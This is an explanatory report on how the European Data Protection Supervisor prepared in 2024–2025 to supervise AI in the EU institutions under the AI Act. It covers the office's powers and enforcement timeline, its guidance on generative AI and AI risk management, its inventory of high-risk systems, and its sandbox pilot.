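# The European Data Protection Supervisor as AI Act authority for the EU institutions, 2024 to 2025

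## The powers the EDPS received and how it prepared to use them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an independent authority. Since 2004, it has checked how the European Union's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies ("the EU institutions") handle personal data. There are about 80 of them, ranging from the European Commission and the European Parliament to agencies such as Europol, which supports national police forces, and Frontex, which works at the EU's external borders.

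The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave the EDPS a second task, supervising AI in the EU institutions. The Act names the EDPS directly for this role, while each member state chooses its own authorities.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions. High-risk systems, mostly those for uses listed in Annex III such as recruitment, policing and border control, must meet strict requirements. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and image generators, and hardly any duties apply to most other software.

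### The mandate and the fines

Article 70(9) gives the EDPS its broadest power by making it the competent authority for supervising the EU institutions wherever they fall under the Act. A member state needs at least two authorities, one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems and one to enforce the rules on the systems themselves. Parisini (2025), an EDPS policy officer, pointed out in the talk *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* that the EU institutions have only the EDPS.

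Article 74(9) gives the EDPS most of its powers by making it the market surveillance authority. The term comes from product safety law, where such an authority takes dangerous toys or machines off the market, and the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) tie the high-risk rules to that body of law. The EDPS's strategy for 2026–2027, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (the "Compass"), lists the powers: the EDPS can demand documents and data, enter premises, inspect without notice, open investigations, restrict or prohibit a system, order its withdrawal and impose penalties. The one exception is the Court of Justice of the European Union acting in its judicial capacity, so the EDPS would have no say if judges used AI to research a case, but it would if the Court's personnel department used AI to sift job applications.

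Market surveillance covers systems already on the market or in use, but Article 43(1) also gives the EDPS a task before release. Providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment and border control tools, check their own compliance before release. For biometric systems (remote identification, sorting people by bodily features, emotion recognition), the Act provides for a notified body, an outside examiner that reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation. A provider can normally choose any notified body, but when the customer is an EU institution, the EDPS fills that role. A private vendor building a system that recognises faces in camera footage for an EU agency would therefore have to apply to the EDPS.

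The EDPS notes in the Compass that providers may instead rely on internal control where Article 43(1) gives them the option. They have that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. Those standards are late, and the longer the delay lasts, the more of these biometric systems the EDPS would have to assess.

Article 100 lets the EDPS fine an EU institution up to EUR 1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to EUR 750 000 for any other breach. In setting a fine, the EDPS must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*. Companies face fines of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice, and EUR 15 million or 3% for most other breaches. National public bodies are perhaps the better comparison, and the Act lets each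 member state decide how far its own authorities can be fined. The new ceilings are higher than those in the data protection regulation for EU institutions, under which the EDPS can fine at most EUR 50 000 per infringement and EUR 500 000 a year, according to its *Administrative Fines and Sanctions under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2019).

A fine would probably affect an agency less than a published finding against it, and an order to switch off a system would probably affect it most. Under Article 100, fines go into the general budget of the Union, which also funds most of the institutions concerned, and a fine must not affect the effective operation of the institution that pays it. The EDPS must also notify the Commission, which is one of the bodies it can fine, of the fines it imposes each year.

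### When each power began

EDPS documents give different dates for the start of enforcement. Parisini told his audience in April 2025 that it had begun that February. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates the office's enforcement powers from August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's chapters take effect at different times under Article 113, and the EDPS's powers are spread across several of them.

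The AI Act's original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and the chapters on governance and penalties from 2 August 2025. The August 2025 group includes Articles 70 and 100, according to the overview in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. The general date applied to Articles 74 and 43, which are outside that group. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the dates for high-risk systems. The amended sequence is as follows.

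| Date | What applies | What it means for the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | The bans bind the EU institutions, but the EDPS cannot yet fine |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 70(9) and 100 | Competent authority, with the power to fine |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 74(9), 43(1) and 57(3) | Market surveillance powers, notified body role, option to run a regulatory sandbox |
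| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | A longer list of prohibited practices to police |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III | First high-risk systems to certify and supervise |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Requirements for high-risk systems in products under Annex I | The same for AI in regulated products |
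| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Systems already in use must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the large border and police databases | The last group must comply |

Parisini was right that the bans applied from February 2025, but the EDPS could not punish a breach until August. The annual report is right about market surveillance but omits the power to fine, which took effect a year earlier. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EDPS could fine an institution for a prohibited practice but did not yet have the inspection powers it would normally use to prove one. This gap mattered less where an AI system processed personal data, as many do, because the EDPS could already investigate under data protection law and ban the processing.

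From August 2026 the EDPS had less to supervise than it had prepared for. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's general application date. It postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. The EDPS's market surveillance powers and notified body role started on time but applied to very little. The Commission had told national delegations in December 2025, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, and that duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that label have no practical effect until then. The EDPS can therefore police little beyond prohibited practices and transparency duties until December 2027.

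The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were not ready, and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The second reason did not apply to the EU institutions, because the Act itself had named their authority in 2024, but they also got the extra time.

### The border and police databases

The longest deadline applies to AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and policing, which are governed by the laws listed in Annex X. These databases include the Schengen Information System (alerts on wanted people and objects), the Visa Information System and Eurodac (asylum seekers' fingerprints). Under Article 111(1), components that go into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, a date also listed in the calendar in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The Act's prohibitions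 apply to these components regardless of the deadline.

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, would have exempted such components from the Act entirely unless a later change to the database's founding law significantly altered their design or purpose. The EDPS objected to such an exemption in its Opinion 44/2023 of October 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. It got part of what it wanted, because the final text replaced the exemption with a deadline.

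The practical argument for delay is that the databases are interlinked and several were still under construction, so new requirements could set back the whole programme. The argument against is that delay postpones protection for visa applicants and asylum seekers, who are badly placed to notice or contest a machine's mistake and have the fewest other remedies. The Act treats migration and border control as high-risk for much the same reason.

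The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 111(1). For other high-risk systems, it moved the cut-off for counting as already in use from 2 August 2026 to the new starting dates of the high-risk rules, but kept the final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. The databases therefore still have five months longer to comply, as in the original Act. Other older systems lose their grace period as soon as their design changes significantly. Article 111(1) contains no such condition, so on its wording an AI component could go through a major redesign in 2028 and still not have to comply until the end of 2030. In the meantime, data protection law applies in full, and the EDPS reports that it audited both the Visa Information System and Eurodac in 2025.

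### The plan, the unit and the money

The EDPS began preparing before the Act came into force. On 14 May 2024 its Secretary-General, Leonardo Cervera Navas, met his counterparts from the other EU institutions and presented a three-part plan covering governance, risk management and supervision. He set out the plan for the public later that month in a blog post, *It's hatched*.

The governance part of the plan was a network of "AI correspondents" in the institutions, drawn from ethics, human rights and intellectual property as well as law and technology. He wanted a pragmatic approach to risk. He wrote that the institutions would be paralysed if every system counted as high-risk, but that ignoring real risks would have serious consequences. He suggested common checklists and a budgeting rule modelled on cybersecurity, which by his account usually takes 10% of IT spending. The supervision part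 of the plan was to set up procedures for complaints and a mechanism for stopping and sanctioning banned uses. The plan also stated that the EDPS needed more resources.

The network was formed that autumn. In October 2024 the EDPS set up an AI Unit. According to Parisini, the unit received seven posts in the 2025 budget and three full-time staff from elsewhere in the office. The EDPS's total budget for 2025 was EUR 26.97 million, 11% more than the year before, an increase the EDPS attributes largely to its new work on AI and cybersecurity.

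Ten people is a small staff for some 80 institutions. As a rough comparison, the Commission estimated in slides for the Council of the EU that its AI Office would need 53 additional full-time staff for the supervisory tasks in the Digital Omnibus proposal, although those tasks cover companies across the EU market. The EDPS seems to share the concern about staffing, since in the Compass it counts "hundreds of AI systems" under its supervision and calls sufficient staff, technical infrastructure and money a precondition for doing the job.

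The office built all this under a Supervisor whose term had expired. Wojciech Wiewiórowski took office on 6 December 2019 for five years. Parliament and the Council, which appoint the Supervisor jointly, had still not completed the selection for the next term by the end of 2025. The data protection regulation for EU institutions allows a Supervisor to stay in post until replaced, and Wiewiórowski was still speaking as Supervisor in March 2026. It is hard to show that the delay slowed the AI work. The unit hired staff and organised itself, and in its data protection role the EDPS continued its investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

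Throughout 2025 the EDPS worked under a general strategy for 2020–2024 that predated its AI mandate, and for AI it had little beyond the plan of May 2024. The Compass filled that gap only for 2026 and 2027. Its four strands are supervising the institutions' systems, contributing to the Act's governance bodies, building the institutions' skills, and working with partners abroad. The Compass is fairly general as a strategy, but its list of unfinished work is more informative. The EDPS still had to establish procedures for handling complaints, imposing fines, auditing AI systems and reporting incidents. Complaints and sanctions had already been in the May 2024 plan, two years earlier.

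### Three roles in one office

The main objection to the arrangement is that a single office certifies biometric systems, polices them once they are in use, and enforces data protection law against the institutions that use them.

The conflict is sharpest between the EDPS's roles as certifier and market surveillance authority. If it approved a face recognition system for an agency and the system later misidentified people, the EDPS would have to investigate whether its own approval was justified. It concedes in the Compass that holding both roles "poses additional challenges". Article 43(1) also gives national market surveillance authorities both roles for systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities intend to use. The overlap is confined to biometrics, which makes the problem smaller but does not resolve it, since biometric systems are among the most intrusive the Act permits.

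The EDPS's AI role may also conflict with its data protection role. The AI Unit wants institutions to come to it early, with unfinished systems and open questions, and its sandbox pilot depends on that. Institutions may hold back if what they show the AI Unit can end up in a data protection case. Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on high-risk systems. The EDPS has to publish the list of such bodies at EU level, and it names three: the European Ombudsman, the authority for European political parties, and itself. One part of the office may therefore ask another for its files. Combining the roles also has some advantages, because many AI cases involve personal data and a single office can draw on two decades of experience with the same 80 bodies.

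The EDPS's response to both problems is functional separation, meaning separate staff and procedures for separate roles within one institution. In the Compass, it accepts that it must act impartially as market surveillance authority under Article 70 and meet the independence rules for notified bodies in Article 31. It could have tried to argue that it had no such obligations. When member states asked whether the AI Office was independent enough to supervise AI systems, the Commission answered that Article 74(8) contains no independence requirement where the Act itself designates the supervisor. That reasoning would seem to apply to the EDPS too.

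The EDPS annual report is inconsistent about how far the office has separated its AI Act tasks from data protection. In the foreword, Wiewiórowski writes that the office "prioritised a strict 'functional separation'" between them in 2025. According to the chapter on AI, the AI Unit only "worked towards" that separation. The chapter's wording is safer to rely on, because later evidence supports it. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament in March 2026, Wiewiórowski (2026) said that the EDPS had created the AI Unit to be organisationally independent of the data protection side. He added that the office was still considering how the two sides should cooperate and share confidential information, and that one option was to reform its rules of procedure.

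By the end of 2025, the EDPS had separated its AI staff from its data protection staff, but both were still under the same Supervisor, and it had not settled the rules between them. It had not yet separated certifying AI systems from policing them, and the AI Unit was responsible for both. The Compass lists procedures and, "when required", functional separation between the two tasks as work for 2026–2027. The lack of separation did no harm in 2025, when the EDPS had no systems to certify, and the postponement of the high-risk rules gives it until December 2027 to finish this work.

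## Guidance on generative AI for the EU institutions

Between June 2024 and November 2025, the EDPS published guidance on generative AI, a revised version of it, and guidance on managing the risks of AI systems in general. It issued all three as data protection authority, not under the AI Act, and said so each time. The first came out on 3 June 2024, before the Act entered into force. The EDPS (2024) said in its press release that it was preparing a separate strategy for its role as AI supervisor.

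The law behind the guidance is Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection regulation for EU institutions. It applies whenever an institution processes personal data, whatever the technology, although it does not mention AI. The guidance is not binding, but an institution that ignores it may still break the regulation. The EDPS, which wrote the guidance, also decides whether to reprimand the institution, ban the processing or impose a fine. The regulation was already in full effect, so institutions had to comply from the first day they used a chatbot, long before most of the AI Act's duties began.

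This legal basis also limits what the guidance covers. The guidance does not help an institution work out whether the AI Act bans a system or treats it as high-risk, and it is of little use for systems that use no personal data. An institution that follows it can still be found in breach of the Act.

### The first version, June 2024

The June 2024 guidance is a series of questions with short answers. It describes generative AI as a kind of machine learning that builds on foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The generation game*, found parts of it accessible, practical and probably relevant to companies too. The EDPS called the guidance a "first step", and most of its advice reappears in the revised version, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025).

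Institutions may use generative AI to provide public services if their own rules allow it and they meet all legal requirements. They first need to know whether a system processes personal data, which can appear in the training data, the users' prompts or the system's answers. If a supplier claims that its system processes none, the institution should ask what controls support the claim.

Every EU institution has a data protection officer, who gives independent advice on the law and helps monitor compliance. The EDPS wants this officer to understand how a system works before the institution buys or builds it, and suggests a task force that includes the officer. The institution remains responsible for compliance. It must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, and revisit the assessment as the system changes.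 If it cannot reduce the risks by reasonable means, it must consult the EDPS.

Finding a lawful basis for processing personal data is harder for EU institutions than for companies. Companies that train models can often rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that requires no consent, but the data protection regulation for EU institutions does not include it. Consent rarely works for training, because a developer cannot realistically ask everyone whose data it has gathered online, and anyone who agrees may later withdraw. Institutions therefore usually have to rely on the ground for tasks in the public interest, which need a basis in EU law.

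The EDPS warns that a model can make false statements about real people even if its training data are good. It says institutions should obtain contractual assurances about accuracy from suppliers, check the output, and reconsider using a system they cannot keep accurate. To illustrate bias, the guidance describes a fictional institution whose speech recognition system makes more errors with some accents, notably those of non-native English speakers. The institution traces the problem to gaps in the training data and considers refining the model with its own data. The example is relevant because most EU officials are not native English speakers.

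People have the right to see, correct and delete their data, but it is difficult to find one person's data in a huge training set. The EDPS recommends keeping traceable records and holding less data.

It also cautioned against web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, mainly out of concern that people lose control of information that others collect without their knowledge. It added that publicly available data remain subject to data protection law, and that scraping might breach the principles of data minimisation and accuracy.

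### What changed in October 2025

The EDPS (2025) published version 2 of its guidance on 28 October 2025, describing it as clearer and more practical, "building on feedback from EUIs". The new definition of generative AI, taken from an IBM Research explainer, covers deep-learning models that generate text, images and other content based on their training data. The change has little legal effect because the regulation applies to any technology.

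The guidance has an important new section on responsibilities. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, a processor acts on a controller's behalf, and joint controllers decide together. The AI Act instead uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", which the EDPS warns do not correspond to the data protection roles.

In one example in the guidance, an institution builds a recruitment tool on a company's language model and sells it to a second institution. The first institution is the controller for developing the tool. The second becomes a controller when it enters its own applicants' data, so it cannot refer applicants to the seller when they ask to see those data. The company that supplied the finished language model is neither controller nor processor for the tool's development. It would have been a processor if it had built the model at the first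 institution's request.

Version 2 requires one lawful basis for developing a system and a separate one for using it. Where an institution relies on the public interest, the more the processing interferes with people's rights, the more detailed the underlying EU law must be. Institutions must also verify that the model they use was not developed by processing personal data unlawfully.

Version 2 also has a new section on purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may collect personal data only for specific purposes and may not reuse them for incompatible ones. The EDPS applies the rule to each stage separately, so training a general language model, fine-tuning it on old recruitment files and using it to screen new applicants are three different purposes. Before fine-tuning a model on those files, an institution must check whether this use is compatible with the purpose for which it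 collected them. The EDPS accepts that developers of general models find it hard to define a purpose in advance, but still expects them to record the type of model and its expected functions.

The EDPS's caution about scraping became more specific. The guidance does not prohibit scraping as such, but an institution relying on the public interest would have to show that it needs scraping to perform tasks that EU law gives it. For most institutions, this probably comes close to a ban. The EDPS recommends using other sources where possible.

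Version 2 also sets a test for suppliers who describe a model as anonymous. For every person whose data was used in training, the chance of extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through queries must be insignificant.

The advice on individuals' rights now covers a system's output about people as well as its training data. In one example, an internal chatbot gives false information about an employee's career. The institution cannot find the source of the error and at first replies that it cannot correct the information. After the employee sends a transcript, the institution instructs the system not to repeat the statement. This stops one false answer but does not change the underlying model. The EDPS says elsewhere that an institution may have to retrain a model if a correction affects the model itself.

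### The risk management guidance of November 2025

Version 2 told institutions to assess risks using guidance that the EDPS had not yet published. That guidance, *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), followed two weeks later, on 11 November. It covers all types of AI but concentrates on technical measures. The EDPS's annual report lists it among the work of the Technology and Privacy Unit, not the AI Unit, which fits the separation of roles the office was trying to establish.

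The method comes from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. An organisation first identifies its risks. It then analyses each one by estimating its likelihood and severity and multiplying the two. Next it evaluates the result against the level of risk it will accept. Finally it treats the risks that are too high, checks whether the measures worked, and repeats the process if necessary.

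The EDPS covers only the identification and treatment of risks, and leaves their analysis and evaluation to each institution because these depend on the context. That is reasonable, but analysis and evaluation are also where an institution keen to launch a system can most easily persuade itself that the risks are small.

The guidance defines a risk as a possible breach of the data protection regulation. As a precondition, the EDPS requires that people can understand both how a system's model works and why it produced a particular result. The guidance then covers four data protection principles and individuals' rights.

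| Area | Examples of risks | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Biased training data, biased design, users misreading results | Bias audits, giving more weight to underrepresented groups |
| Accuracy | Invented facts, performance that declines as conditions change | Human review, monitoring, regular retraining |
| Data minimisation | Collecting data without clear criteria | Training on a representative sample, anonymised data |
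| Security | A model revealing its training data, leaks through software interfaces | Artificial training data, encryption, access controls |
| Individuals' rights | Inability to find, correct or delete a person's data | Detailed records of data sources, "machine unlearning", output filters |

The EDPS distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. In data protection law, it means that the data about a person are correct, while in AI development it means the share of a system's answers that are right. A system that is right 95% of the time may still produce false data about people in the other 5% of its answers.

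The guidance has separate checklists for systems institutions build and systems they buy. The checklist for building a system starts with the design and the collection of training data, where the institution can correct problems itself. When an institution buys a system, the checklist starts with the call for tenders, and the main early risk is unclear information from the supplier. The EDPS wants institutions to assess risks before they commit any budget. They should ask suppliers how the model works, where the training data came from, how the supplier tested the system, and whether error rates differ between groups of people. From the testing stage onwards, the two checklists contain nearly the same risks, so an institution that buys a system still has to test and monitor it.

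The list for bought-in systems includes no risks at the award and contract stage, even though the guidance on generative AI relies on contracts to secure accurate data. Some of the suggested tests are also out of date. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two language-model benchmarks from 2018 and 2019, stopped separating strong models from weak ones years ago.

### Example: a chatbot for the public

The October 2025 checklist has nine steps. An agency could use it, for example, when it wants to buy a chatbot that answers the public's questions about its work and job vacancies.

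1. Purpose and legal basis: the agency records what the chatbot is for and chooses a lawful ground. In the EDPS's own chatbot example, the ground is the users' consent.
2. Roles: the agency is the controller for the conversations, and a supplier that runs the chatbot on its behalf is a processor. If the supplier also used the conversations to improve its own products, it would probably be a controller for that use.
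3. Records: the agency adds the chatbot to its records of processing activities.
4. Risk assessment: the agency applies the November 2025 guidance. Likely risks include false answers about named officials and, if the chatbot draws on internal documents, leaks of personal data from them.
5. Impact assessment: the agency checks whether it needs one. A new technology that is open to the whole public points towards yes.
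6. Data protection principles: the agency publishes a privacy notice, limits the data it collects, secures them and sets a retention period, which is 30 days in the EDPS's example.
7. Individuals' rights: the agency sets up a procedure for requests. A user who asks for old conversations must receive them or learn that the agency no longer has them.
8. Supplier checks: the agency obtains the supplier's documentation and signs a data processing agreement. It also has to check any transfers of data outside the European Economic Area.
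9. Accountability: the agency documents its safeguards and its conclusion that the chatbot complies.

The first and eighth steps are the hardest. Consent covers only the person typing, not a neighbour or named official they ask about. The agency could instead rely on a public-interest task, which under the regulation includes the management and functioning of the institutions, but it would still need a sufficiently clear basis in EU law. The agency is also supposed to verify that the underlying model was lawfully developed. It can rarely inspect the training data of a commercial language model, so it will probably have to rely on the supplier's documents.

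The agency would also have to establish whether it is the chatbot's deployer or its provider under the AI Act, which would apply even if the chatbot processed no personal data. If the agency buys a finished product, the supplier is the provider, but if it has a chatbot developed and launches it under its own name, the agency becomes the provider and takes on more duties. In both cases, the agency is a controller for data protection purposes.

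The agency would also have to rule out the practices that Article 5 bans, such as manipulating users in ways likely to cause significant harm, and work out whether the system is high-risk. A chatbot that only gives information about vacancies is not high-risk. If the agency later used the chatbot to rank applicants, it would fall under Annex III, and the duties from December 2027 would include human oversight, keeping logs and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The EDPS presumes that a system that is high-risk under the Act because of its impact on fundamental rights is also high-risk under data protection law if it processes personal data, so the agency would then also need a data protection impact assessment.

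Article 50 applies even to the simple version of the chatbot. The provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark the text it generates as artificial in a machine-readable way. In its original wording, Article 4 also required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, the AI Office oversees the duties of the company behind that model.

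The EDPS does not seem to have issued guidance on generative AI under the AI Act by the end of 2025. The annual report's account of its AI Act work mentions no such guidance. An agency with questions about generative AI under the Act would have had to consult the Act, Commission material, or the network of AI correspondents.

### Unauthorised use and criticism

The checklist is designed for tools that an institution selects and assesses before anyone uses them. According to the EDPS, staff in the EU institutions also use tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for work, in some cases without authorisation. The EDPS describes this as part of "shadow IT", technology that employees use without their organisation's knowledge or approval. An employee who pastes a personnel file into a public chatbot without authorisation skips all nine steps. The institution has no record of the processing and no agreement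 with the supplier, and it may never find out where the data went.

The EDPS gives no figures on how common this is and bases its account partly on exchanges with data protection officers. It received 97 admissible data breach notifications in 2025 and attributed 57 to human error, but it does not report how many involved AI tools. Such cases are probably underreported, since employees would have to admit to using a tool without permission.

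The EDPS advises institutions to include unauthorised use of generative AI in their risk assessments and to strengthen IT oversight. Offering staff an approved alternative, such as the Commission's assistant GPT@EC, might do more to reduce such use, since generative AI is already the most common type of AI that institutions report using.

Published criticism of the guidance is limited. Mondaq's *Inside the EDPS AI Risk Management Framework for EU EUIs* describes the scope of the risk guidance as "deliberately narrow" and criticises the EDPS for disclaiming responsibility, but accepts that the document has practical value. In a broad disclaimer, the EDPS warns that nobody should rely on the document "as a set of compliance guidelines" and that its list of risks and measures is not exhaustive.

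The EDPS does not appear to have replied to this criticism, but it explains in the guidance why it stayed general. The technology changes quickly, so the EDPS tried to cover as many situations as possible and did not prescribe specific technical measures. It also acknowledges that some questions are still open. The pace of change was a good reason to stay general in June 2024, and the checklist and additional examples in version 2 made the advice more specific.

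The same reason is less convincing for leaving open how much suppliers should disclose. The EDPS recognises that many AI providers may reveal little about their training data, but calls some transparency "fundamental", including on the data's statistical properties. Institutions need to know these properties to check whether the people in the training data resemble those whose data the system will process. The EDPS does not say how detailed this information must be, so each institution has to judge whether a supplier has disclosed enough.

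## The inventory of AI systems and the sandbox pilot

Until August 2026, the EDPS could not use the AI Act to inspect an AI system or demand documents about it, so its AI Unit relied on what the institutions were willing to share. It built a network of contacts, asked institutions to check themselves for banned practices, compiled an inventory of their AI systems and started a sandbox pilot to help test one of those systems.

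### The correspondents and the letter on banned practices

The AI Act Correspondents Network grew out of the plan that Leonardo Cervera Navas presented in May 2024. Institutions voluntarily appoint members with legal, technical or policy backgrounds. Cervera Navas's *Safe and Ethical AI* puts the network's membership at one hundred, or little more than one per institution.

The EDPS modelled the network of correspondents partly on the network of the institutions' data protection officers, but correspondents have a weaker position. The AI Act does not require an institution to have a correspondent, so correspondents learn about their colleagues' AI projects only as far as the institution lets them.

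At the first meeting, in January 2025, the EDPS explained the Act's timetable, its main roles and when supervisors would become involved. The second, in October 2025, covered assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and early results from the inventory, and included a briefing from the Commission's AI Office. The EDPS also expects correspondents to warn it about new risks and compliance problems.

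Shortly before the Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, the EDPS sent the institutions a formal letter asking them to check whether any of their AI practices were prohibited, stop any that were and report back. Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament that the letter was part of a "soft approach to enforcement" and that the institutions had reported no prohibited practices.

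That result is plausible, since few EU agencies have any reason to run a social scoring scheme. But an institution could also have failed to recognise a banned practice, or recognised one and not declared it. Some of the bans are hard to apply. The Act prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and a police agency may disagree in good faith with its supervisor about what "solely" means. A personnel department might also buy interview software without realising that it infers applicants' emotions.

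Wiewiórowski did not say how many institutions had replied, and the EDPS had no inspection powers under the Act to check their answers. The answers also date from early 2025, before many of the institutions' current systems were in use. The letter was still worth sending, because an institution later found to have run a banned system will find it harder to claim it did not know.

### How the EDPS compiled the inventory

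The EDPS then made a broader request, asking institutions which AI systems they used or planned to use and which of these might be high-risk. Participation was voluntary, and the institutions assessed their own systems. The EDPS published the results on 4 December 2025 in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies*.

According to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*, the mapping was one of the first by any market surveillance authority under the Act. The EDPS intended it to encourage institutions to start their own inventories and to identify conditions specific to them that might matter for future implementing rules. The EDPS also used it to decide where to focus its supervision and what expertise it needed.

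The EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026) gives the total as around 186 systems in use or planned. In the Compass, the EDPS gives a compatible but less precise figure of "more than one hundred" systems deployed or under development. A total of 186 is just over two systems per institution. That seems low, since the Commission alone could probably list dozens, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

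The total is lower than the true number, by an amount that depends partly on how many institutions answered. The EDPS covers the response rate in a section of the mapping report but omits it from its annual report, its activity report and the Compass. Readers of those three documents cannot tell whether an institution missing from the total has no AI or did not reply.

Institutions that did reply may have missed some of their systems. Velatir's *The EDPS Report Reveals What Most Organizations Already Suspect* argues that voluntary surveys overlook tools that employees adopt without approval, and that staff often do not recognise software as AI. Velatir has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that detects such tools. But the EDPS has also reported unauthorised use of chatbots in the institutions, and Velatir quotes the EDPS's finding that institutions "often face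 difficulties when defining an AI system as high-risk". In a speech in May, the EDPS (2026) called the result a "preliminary picture".

### What the institutions reported

Institutions use AI systems more often than they develop them, and most rely on off-the-shelf products from outside suppliers. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which for these products is usually the supplier. So to check whether an agency's recruitment software meets those requirements, the EDPS will often need documents that the agency does not have.

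Generative AI was the most common technology among all the reported systems, but other types of machine learning were more common among the potential high-risk ones. The EDPS does not explain the difference, which probably reflects what the systems are used for. Institutions use generative AI largely for general office work such as drafting and summarising, which the Act hardly regulates, while border and police agencies have long used software that compares images or sorts records. If the EDPS concentrated on chatbots, it would cover much of what staff use every day but miss many of the systems that can do the most harm.

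Many systems, including potentially high-risk ones, were still being piloted or developed, so the EDPS could influence their design, but the inventory will soon be out of date. The EDPS reports in the Compass that institutions have since begun to explore agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

Potential high-risk uses were concentrated in employment, including recruitment, and in what the EU calls the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes policing, migration and border control. The EDPS has made study visits to Europol and Frontex to prepare for supervising them. Some of these systems will be harder to supervise because the institutions share them with member states.

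### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some institutions told the EDPS that a system with a use listed in Annex III was nevertheless not high-risk. They relied on Article 6(3), which exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. At least one of four conditions must apply:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by language
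- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished assessment
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The institutions reported little profiling, but the EDPS had not verified this. They judged for themselves whether their systems profiled people and whether the exemption applied. An institution that does not realise that ranking job applicants usually involves profiling could fail to report it and wrongly apply the exemption. The inventory would then understate both the amount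 of profiling and the number of high-risk systems.

The exemptions had no legal effect in 2025, but they indicate how institutions expect to classify their systems. Under the Act, the provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. An institution that buys a system will therefore usually depend on its supplier's assessment.

The Act as adopted also required providers to register exempted systems in an EU database. In January 2026, in response to the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, argued for keeping this duty. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* gives public accountability as one of their reasons. The EDPS also has a practical interest in registration, because without it the office would have to make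 inquiries to learn which systems providers had exempted.

### What a full sandbox offers

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which an organisation tests something new under a regulator's guidance. Regulators sometimes relax rules for participants. The idea began in financial regulation about ten years ago, according to FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute. The AI Act originally required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. Article 57(3) allows the EDPS to set one up for the EU institutions but does not require it to.

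In a full sandbox, the participant and the authority first agree a plan that sets out the aims, activities and conditions of the test. Besides giving advice, the authority writes an exit report at the end on the activities, the results and what the participant learned. The participant can use this report as evidence of compliance, and market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it positively into account. For an EU institution's biometric system, the EDPS could end up relying on its own exit report when it certified the system.

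Article 57(12) also bars the authority from fining a participant for breaching the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant is still liable for any damage it causes to others, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds serious risks that the participant cannot reduce.

The protection extends to fines under other laws, including data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervising the test and gave guidance on compliance. For EU institutions, the data protection authority is also the EDPS. An institution would therefore be protected from fines under both the AI Act and data protection law only if the data protection side of the office joined the AI Unit in the sandbox, even though the EDPS is trying to keep the two separate.

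### The pilot

The EDPS launched its sandbox pilot in October 2025, around the second meeting of the correspondents. Most of the practical work seems to have come later, since the activity report describes 2025 as preparation for a rollout in 2026, and Cervera Navas dates the launch to 2026. Participation is voluntary.

In the Compass, the EDPS calls the pilot a "preliminary phase" for trying out procedures and gaining experience. It distinguishes the pilot from a legal sandbox under Article 57, which did not yet apply when the pilot began. The EDPS offers participants guidance tailored to their system, but in its main accounts of the pilot it does not promise a plan, an exit report or protection from fines. It may well write something like a plan or a report for practice, but neither would have the legal effect that Article 57 gives such documents.

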